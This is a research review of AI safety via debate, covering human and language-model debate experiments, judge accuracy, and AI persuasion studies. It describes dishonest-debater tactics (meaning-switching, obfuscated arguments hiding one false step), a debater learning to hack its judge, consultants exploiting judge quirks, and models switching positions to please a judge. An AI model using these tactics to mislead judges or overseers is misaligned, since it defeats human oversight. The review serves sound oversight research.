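*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. The debaters were researchers and hired contractors. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, but never reported reaching that target.

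The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried hidden passages, but settled on physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts. They avoided questions that only observation could settle. For example, videos show how a falling slinky behaves, but none of the debaters could explain why.

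The team first planned to show transcripts to many Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines, one with no help and one with a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so the researchers gave up on statistical comparisons and worked, mostly among themselves, on finding and fixing the causes of failure.

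### How dishonest debaters won, and the rules that followed

In the early debates, debaters took turns writing free text. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also be the first to present a breakdown of the problem, making it misleading but filling it with individually true statements, which left the honest debater attacking the opponent's framework.

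The team responded with a structured format. Both debaters write at the same time. Each makes a positive case of two to four short claims and objects to parts of the other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection then becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the dispute is narrow enough to judge. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

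Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Debaters could not reliably explain this trick within 250 characters to someone who knew little about displacement.

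The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a statement, before it knew how the debate would go. The honest debater can then attack the step that fails under the meaning the copy commits to, or show the judge the contradiction if its answers vary. With AI debaters, this only requires saving a copy of the model. For people, the team used a good-faith version, in which the debaters go back and replay the debate if an answer surprises the opponent. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but gave no counts. In the idealised theory, it extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

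Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, list several smaller repairs:

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true but together they mislead | Debaters can make "which answer is better, given these claims?" the subject of the next round |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs a few points |
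| A debater who says 99.99% beats one who correctly says 98%, because the event usually happens | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |
| The honest debater knows that one of two claims is false but not which | Debaters answer the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

When the team again recruited online workers as judges, many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These criteria selected careful judges who still needed the debate.

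Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on, and look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases. The assumption may be false in real use, but the researchers argued that complete honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, however the judge decides debates between two liars. They were less sure about training, because early on the debaters may both be dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly more honest.

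### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

None of these rules solved the obfuscated-arguments problem. The team first encountered it in a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that the distances would be equal without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

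A simplified version of an example from Barnes and Christiano shows why this is so damaging. Suppose *N* is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can prove that *N* is not prime without revealing its factors.

1. The dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime. To support this, they divide all the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 blocks and claim of each block that it contains no factor of *N*.
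2. The smaller factor lies in exactly one block, so 1,023 of these claims are true and one is false.
3. The honest debater has run the test and knows that the conclusion is false. Naming the false claim would mean factoring *N*, which neither debater can do.
4. The rules require the honest debater to pick a part of the argument to dispute. They can only guess, and the chance of guessing the right block is 1 in 1,024.
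5. The judge checks the chosen block, correctly finds no factor in it, and decides for the liar.

The judge has made no mistake about anything they examined. Giving weight to the honest debater's protest that there must be an error somewhere would not reliably help, because a dishonest debater can make the same protest against a long argument that is sound. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, finds nothing wrong with the steps they check, and hears one debater insist that an error is likely and the other that it is not. A judge who trusts every argument that nobody has refuted will accept false arguments of this kind, while one who sides with the doubter will reject true conclusions that need long arguments.

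Checking more steps helps very little. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flawed step. If the judge checks 20 random steps and finds no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only about 50.5%. If the judge checks 500 and finds no flaw, it rises to only about 67%.

The liar does not need to know where the flaw is either. To defend a false claim *F*, they pick some statement *A* that seems about 50% likely and assert both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. An opponent who does not know whether *A* is true cannot tell which to attack. The liar can split each assertion again in the same way, giving four claims with one false, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds.

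Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime-number example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it. A failure to find errors in the proof would then count for more than a failure to find a factor. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, with no obvious way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too. The team mapped out less than half of two of them and already had around 30 steps in each. If a judge is 96% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is 29%.

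One solution that readers of the post suggested was to make both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for unsupported steps. This works only if the full argument is short enough to write down. Readers also suggested debating whether the argument is suspicious, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that an approach is messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why long arguments may be hard to avoid. An AI system can reach an answer through a short computation even when a version that humans could check would be far too long for the system to produce.

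Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. Later theoretical work, such as prover-estimator debate, tries to avoid the problem by adding assumptions.

There is little evidence that physics arguments have this property. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and the people who judged the arguments indistinguishable had also helped design the debates. Barnes and Christiano were unsure how much the tactic helped a dishonest debater in free-text debates, where simpler tricks were already available. The logical point does not depend on the sessions, however. For debate to favour the truth, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw, so a sincere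 and careful judge is not enough.

### Paid advisers on mathematics problems

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether people can learn from two informed speakers who want opposite things. They recruited 324 students at a large public university to answer two-option problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Students had 60 seconds per problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave problems blank.

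For each problem, the experimenters picked two participants as advisers and showed them the correct answer. One adviser earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered incorrectly. The other adviser's payments were the reverse. The students knew about this arrangement but not which adviser had which incentive. In the basic condition, each adviser named an answer, true or false. Other conditions added a fine for lying, or a 50% chance that the experimenters would replace any false statement with the truth before the students saw it.

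The condition closest to debate let advisers give reasons. Each had up to three turns to defend an answer and reply to the other, using reasons from a supplied list or their own. Students read the transcript before answering. Boudreau and McCubbins estimated the following changes, in percentage points:

| Condition | Advisers telling the truth, compared with answers only | Students answering correctly, compared with no advisers |
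|---|---|---|
| Answers only | – | +14 (not significant) |
| Answers only, $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| Answers only, $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| Answers only, $15 fine | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of correction | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of correction, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

Blank answers counted as not correct, so part of each gain may come from students answering more often. According to the paper's abstract, competition alone improved decisions, but the detailed results give weaker support for this. The improvement came from cases in which both advisers happened to name the right answer. Students apparently assumed that opponents who agreed were telling the truth, and this assumption was nearly always right because both advisers lied in only two cases.

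Fines made advisers much more truthful. With the usual 11 students, an adviser could earn at most $5.50 by misleading everyone, so a $15 fine made lying unprofitable. Advisers could still profit from lying under a $1 fine, yet it made them about as truthful as the larger fines did. But these results provide little evidence about whether judges can tell truth from falsehood, because students mostly had to follow two advisers who agreed. The experimenters also had to know the answers to fine liars. In debate nobody knows them, so the judge's verdict has to discourage lying instead.

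The exchange of reasons is more informative. In it, the adviser who gained from right answers always told the truth and the other always lied, so students faced a disagreement every time. They still did much better than students working alone.

Compared with seeing only the advisers' answers, however, reading their reasons seems to have helped only on easy problems. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Boudreau and McCubbins divided the same data by difficulty, calling a problem hard if fewer than half the unaided students had solved it. Their estimates of average earnings per problem were:

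| Condition | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Answers only | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Exchange of reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Answers only, $15 fine for lying | 53 cents | 40 cents |

These are regression estimates, which is why one exceeds the 50-cent maximum. If nobody left a problem blank, 45 cents would mean that 95% of answers were correct, and 12 cents would mean 62%. On hard problems, students who read the advisers' reasons earned no more than those who saw only their answers. This comparison is slightly biased against reasons, because advisers who gave only answers sometimes both named the correct one. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons on hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the advisers ended up accusing each other of lying.

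Mathematical ability mattered less than difficulty. Students with below-median SAT mathematics scores earned 9 cents per problem unaided and 27 cents with an exchange of reasons, while those above the median went from 16 to 34 cents. Irving and Askell had suspected that debate would worsen the judgments of people below some threshold of ability. These students showed no sign of that, but they were all at university, and the problems had short solutions, which left little room for the long arguments that defeated the honest side in the physics debates.

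## Do more persuasive debaters help judges find the truth?

Michael and colleagues' comparison of skilled people with GPT-4 was a weak test of whether debate helps judges more as debaters improve. A cleaner test uses only language models as debaters. Researchers can build a series of debaters from weak to strong, have each argue both sides of the same questions, and check whether the judge becomes more or less accurate as the debaters get better at winning. Three teams did this in 2023 and 2024, using QuALITY questions about a passage the judge could not see.

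### Training a debater and a judge together

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate. In the company's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so this time each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's and had to anticipate objections. The researchers told the judge, also a version of Claude 2, to trust only quotations that software had checked against the passage.

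The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the debater to argue for both answers to a question. They rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred that answer, regardless of whether it was correct. Alongside the debater, they trained the judge on the correct answers so that it would learn which arguments to believe.

In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a trick for defending wrong answers. It would admit that the other answer might look right "at first glance", then claim that a closer look supported its own. The judge responded well to this opening. This small-scale judge hacking stopped once the judge was learning too.

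Over 50 training steps, the debaters became better at winning, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. But these figures average over weak and strong debaters, so the rise reflects the judge's training. For any given judge, stronger debaters made no clear difference to accuracy, perhaps because Claude 2 was not capable enough. A gap in skill between the two debaters strongly affected the verdict, so a skilled liar had a real chance of beating a weaker honest opponent.

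### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

Khan and colleagues varied debaters' skill much more widely, in a study that won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words simultaneously, seeing only the previous rounds. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so the judge had about as much to read in both formats. The questions were all about science-fiction stories and were selected more strictly from QuALITY's hard subset.

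The researchers average each debater's win rate over both sides of every question, then find the Elo ratings that best predict these averages. For debaters with ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂,

average win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%, and a 100-point lead predicts 64%. Calculating these ratings doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could track them even on questions beyond human knowledge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) later used the same design and win-rate measure.

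When a model debates a copy of itself, its separate ratings for defending correct answers, *E*ᶜ, and incorrect ones, *E*ᴵ, predict the judge's accuracy:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴵ − *E*ᶜ)/400)).

The judge's predicted accuracy depends only on the gap between a debater's ratings on the correct and incorrect sides. It is 50% when the ratings are equal and 76% when the correct side is rated 200 points higher. A debater that gains 100 points on both sides becomes much more persuasive, but the judge's predicted accuracy doesn't change. More persuasive debaters can help the judge only if they improve more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods.

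### How to make a debater stronger

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters from four language models, including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They varied the debaters' skill with best-of-*N* sampling, usually with GPT-4-Turbo as the scorer. Like the judge, the scorer had no access to the story. It received each candidate argument with a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong", and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct.

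In one example, the debater had to argue that Corrigan, the narrator of a story, does not admire a man he meets who claims to be an alien. The scorer gave one version of the argument a probability of 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the debater would use the first. Both scores are high because the dummy reply contains no evidence for the other side.

Some debaters also used critique and refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, the scorer picked the most useful one, and the debater revised its argument. Best-of-*N* produced more persuasive debaters than critique and refinement for the same number of model calls, though its gains levelled off after 16 samples for GPT-4-Turbo.

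### Results with model judges

The main results used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for debaters and consultants alike.

| Judge's help | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaided baseline) | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | About 89% or higher |

The human figure for the full story comes from QuALITY's own readers. The model judge scored 48% unaided, which suggests that it had not memorised the stories' answers. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a judge with access to the story. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate also beat consultancy with each of the other model judges, and stronger judges benefited more.

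The model judges favored longer arguments even when these were worse, so Khan and colleagues enforced strict word limits. The judges also sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judges were overconfident and sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

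To test whether more persuasive debaters help judges find the truth, the researchers ran a tournament in which each of the 20 debaters played four matches. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although they were less accurate overall.

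This is the study's most important result because it suggests that rewarding debaters for winning can make the judge more accurate. The paper calls it weak evidence that ideal debaters would reveal the truth. One reason for caution is that a debater's rating depended more on the underlying language model than on best-of-*N* or critique, so the trend is partly a comparison between more and less capable models. GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than the weaker models and found longer genuine ones. Careful reading and accurate quotation make a debater more persuasive, and they probably help most on the side that the story supports. A model might also become more persuasive in ways that don't help the judge, such as by learning which false claims a judge tends to accept.

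The trend also depended on which model scored and chose the arguments. When the researchers used GPT-4-Base, a version not trained as an assistant, instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the judge was less accurate and the link between skill and accuracy was weaker.

Longer debates did not help either. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became significantly less accurate after the second round. The researchers suspected that the dishonest side became more convincing as a debate continued.

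### Why better consultants made the judge worse

With a single consultant, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-*N* made consultants more persuasive. Consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training the models as assistants had already made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. That would leave the most room to improve on wrong answers, where sampling many arguments could turn up deceptive approaches the models would not normally use.

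But part of this decline follows from how win rate is defined. A consultant's win rate is how often the judge agrees with it, and half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. Suppose a judge agrees with 90 out of 100 consultants. At least 40 of those 90 must be wrong, so at most 60 of the judge's 100 verdicts can be correct. Debate has no such limit, because the judge must reject one side every time.

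In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael object that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Consultancy might have looked much better with a more sceptical judge.

The objection is weaker for human judges, who were far less credulous than GPT-4-Turbo but still did better with debate than with a consultant. It therefore applies mainly to the 22-point gap found with the model judge and to the claim that persuasive consultants do harm.

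### Results with human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 after training. They selected judges who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well, without checking who was most accurate, because developers would not have the right answers in real use. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could question the models between rounds (*p* = 0.048). Debate judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions. This weakens one explanation for the success of the 2023 human debates, which is that judges could ask for what they needed. But the debaters here were models, which may have been worse than people at answering.

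Human judges in debates were slightly underconfident, unlike the model judges. When people only read transcripts, they were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining up to six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

The unaided score of 60% comes from a separate trial with 24 questions, so the 28-point improvement from debate was measured across different sets of questions. Debate and consultancy were compared on the same questions.

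There is less evidence that greater skill helped human judges. In another trial, people judged debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Model judges had rated them at 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. Human judges were less accurate with both weaker debaters than with GPT-4 models, but they were about equally accurate with each of the two, despite the 139-point difference in rating. The researchers concluded that people and models find different things persuasive.

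In the trials with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge ranged from 86% to 92%. These trials included an early version with no best-of-*N* or critique. Accuracy with the most heavily optimised debaters was 88%. The questions being debated varied between trials, so small effects could be hidden, but there is no sign that best-of-*N* helped people judge more accurately. Using GPT-4 instead of a weaker model did make a visible difference. Anthony Fleming, in a small replication for an AI alignment course, also found that debate could work without optimising the models for persuasion.

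### What went wrong, and whether quotations did the work

The researchers read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. Some had several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Honest side chose its quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | – | 26% |
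| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |

In many stories, the honest debater did not quote a passage that would have settled the dispute. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, were limiting accuracy, which suggests that better models would raise it further. But better models should also be better at building a false case from genuine quotations, and an analysis of past errors cannot show which improvement would matter more.

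Another objection is that the experiments may show that persuasive debaters are good at finding evidence, rather than that their arguments lead judges to the truth. The judge always knew which quotations were genuine, and genuine passages are more likely to support the truth. A model judge was less accurate when it saw only arguments, without the quotation system, because the dishonest side could more easily invent things. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations.

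The paper acknowledges that its results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater could make up a different story. It argues that useful debates will usually rest on something the judge can check, such as trusted publications, experimental data in physics or simulations in mathematics. That is plausible for many questions, but in the obfuscated physics arguments, the debaters disputed a long chain of reasoning that no quotation could have settled.

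The choice of task may also have favoured debate. The same researchers had first tried debate on ten standard benchmarks, with the same model as debaters and judge and no information hidden. On nine of them, debate did worse than having the model answer alone. Models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, and rewording the instructions did not fix this. The researchers chose QuALITY partly because its stories contain enough material to make a plausible case for either side.

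Debaters from 2023 are also a poor guide to current systems, and recent experiments with much stronger models have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate helped human judges but did not reliably help model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a benefit on coding and logic tasks with no hidden information, but only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither result settles whether the link found in 2024 between debater skill and judge accuracy holds for today's models.

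### Training debaters to win

Best-of-*N* sampling puts only mild pressure on a debater. The best of 16 arguments is still one the model would write fairly often, so sampling is unlikely to find a strategy the model almost never uses. Khan and colleagues used it to simulate optimisation against the judge and left training to future work. Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters directly.

They first trained the judge to be less credulous and to give more accurate probabilities. Before this training, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies of debate and consultancy, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, which made it more accurate and better calibrated in both formats.

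The researchers first trained the debater, a small open model called Llama-3-8B, to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates, some by people and most by GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. After two turns this produced four transcripts, and the judge gave a final probability that the debater's side was right in each one. The reward *r* for a speech was the average of these probabilities over the transcripts containing it.

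Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also took account of how much better it did. For speeches *y*₀ and *y*₁, they set a target preference of

*P*(*y*₀ preferred) = σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and γ was 7 for debate. If the judge ends with 80% confidence after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is about 80%. If the judge's confidence differs by only one point, the target is about 52%, so the model learns very little from the pair. The model has an implied preference of its own,

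σ(β[log(π(*y*₀)/π₀(*y*₀)) − log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁))]),

where π is the probability the model currently gives a speech, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β controls how strongly the method discourages large changes. Training moves the implied preference towards the target. Correct answers play no part in it.

After full training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the imitators (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Accuracy rose with debating skill on both easier and harder questions. A question counted as hard if the imitator picked the wrong answer when asked which one it would rather defend.

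This is stronger evidence than the earlier trend across different models, because the underlying model stayed the same and only its training changed. But the improvement is small, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety research, also calls it modest. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, but the debaters were 8-billion-parameter models, otherwise far less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about debaters who can reason better than the judge. Later reinforcement-learning runs optimized the debaters against the judge more strongly than two rounds of DPO could.

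### Consultancy with a less credulous judge

The researchers also trained consultants. The judge agreed with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end of training, but its accuracy neither rose nor fell as they improved. The harm that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have depended on their judge's willingness to agree. The claim that debate benefits more than consultancy from greater skill still holds, in a weaker form.

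To find out where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues tested double consultancy alongside "ensembled consultancy", in which the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately instead of reading both together, and the researchers average the results. This can correct for a judge that believes everyone or no one. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training, was as follows:

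| Format | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The judge was three points more accurate with double consultancy than with the ensembled version, so part of double consultancy's benefit comes from seeing the two cases side by side. Accuracy differed by only two points between double consultancy and debate, which suggests that rebuttal added little, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be debate's main strength. The researchers found apparent rebuttals in the transcripts but little evidence that they changed verdicts.

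Debaters and consultants learned different habits. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the version that only imitated speeches. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against, while the debaters had learned to write speeches that other judges also found convincing. This may be because an opponent with better evidence makes tactics such as repetition less effective.

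### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In the QuALITY experiments, a debater counts as lying when it defends the answer marked wrong. But a debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer is not lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's own view affects how persuasive it is.

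The researchers used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. They put each of 300 questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated in pairs, each defending both positions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

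All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended positions they believed. They also did better as consultants when arguing for their own views. The paper interprets this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters from the start. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of who argued for which side. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs had a substantial influence, but they did not measure those beliefs. If the judge shared the models' views, those views would win more often even if the models argued no better for them than against them. Dropping the questions on which models wavered may have made shared views more likely, because it kept dilemmas with an obvious answer,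 such as whether a personal trainer should lie about having certifications.

They also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without saying which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and said they offered more evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models argue better for what they believe. The researchers suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. If the models shared the judge's views, that would explain both findings, since a weaker argument can still win when the judge already agrees with it.

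Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's view, then asked the model which position it wanted to defend. All four models often switched from their own view to the side the judge was likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. In versions of debate where debaters choose their own answers, such as Irving and colleagues' original game, a debater trying to win may therefore choose the answer the judge already favours over the one it believes.

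The order of speaking also affected the result. In some debates, one model wrote first in each round and the other read its argument before replying, which gave the second speaker an extra chance to attack and the last word. In five of the six pairings, the judge favoured the second speaker far more often than chance would explain. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time. Developers who want debaters to take turns would have to run each debate again with the other side going first, because if they reordered a finished transcript, the judge would read replies before the arguments they answer.

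## Persuasion and accuracy when there is no opponent

In a debate, the honest side has to undo any effect the dishonest side's argument has on the judge. Consultancy offers one way to measure that effect, and Khan and colleagues' model judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Researchers who study AI persuasion for other reasons, such as the risk of propaganda, have measured it on a much larger scale. In most of their experiments, one AI speaker talks to one listener, and the researchers record how much the listener's views change. If true claims were more persuasive than false ones even without an opponent, debaters would have a reason to be honest before the other side spoke.

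### Questions with known answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people who earned money for winning them over. For each question, the researchers randomly told the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People working alone got 70.2% right, and those with a partner scored as follows:

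| Partner | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12 when it argued for right ones. But as Liu and colleagues point out, accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Relative to that room, Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Its truthful arguments removed about two-fifths of the errors people made alone, while its deceptive arguments led them to miss only about a fifth of the questions they would have got right.

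Quiz takers also chose Claude's answer far more often when it was right (82% of the time) than when it was wrong (45%), so a system rewarded for agreement would have done better by being honest. But much of this gap comes from what the quiz takers already knew. If people started at even odds and Claude could move them 14 points in either direction, it would persuade them 64% of the time whichever answer it defended, and honesty would not increase its reward.

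*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that case. Its questions, mostly about physics and probability, were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% right. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. It changed the student's mind 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

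Across the four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when students had been very confident in their original answer. One explanation is that confident students more often knew something they could check the argument against. Debate is meant for questions where the judge has little knowledge of this kind.

Feedback strongly affected which models students followed. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates also learned the right answer each time, but nobody could give judges that feedback on questions beyond human knowledge.

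People can sometimes supply their own feedback. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's arguments for wrong answers became less effective as the quiz went on, while its arguments for right answers did not weaken significantly. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

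Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In three of the four experiments, average belief changed as follows:

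| Model | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only truthful arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the average effects of arguing for and against the theories did not differ significantly, but arguing for the truth produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, listeners rated the arguments for the theories as stronger.

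The instruction to be truthful cut the misleading effect by almost two-thirds and left the correcting effect nearly intact. Among checkable claims made in support of the theories, the share that was plainly false fell from 23% to 6%. Much of the conspiracy side's persuasiveness had evidently come from freedom to invent evidence. Verified quotations limit that freedom in hidden-passage debates. But a debater trained only to win would have no reason to obey that instruction when a false claim worked better.

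After the first experiment, another copy of the model spoke to the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory. It told them that the AI had misled them, and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is the closest any of these single-speaker experiments comes to including an opponent, and it suggests that a rebuttal can reverse the effect of a misleading case. But the second speaker began by announcing that the first had lied, and nobody replied to it, which are advantages no debater would have.

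### Political chatbots and the number of claims

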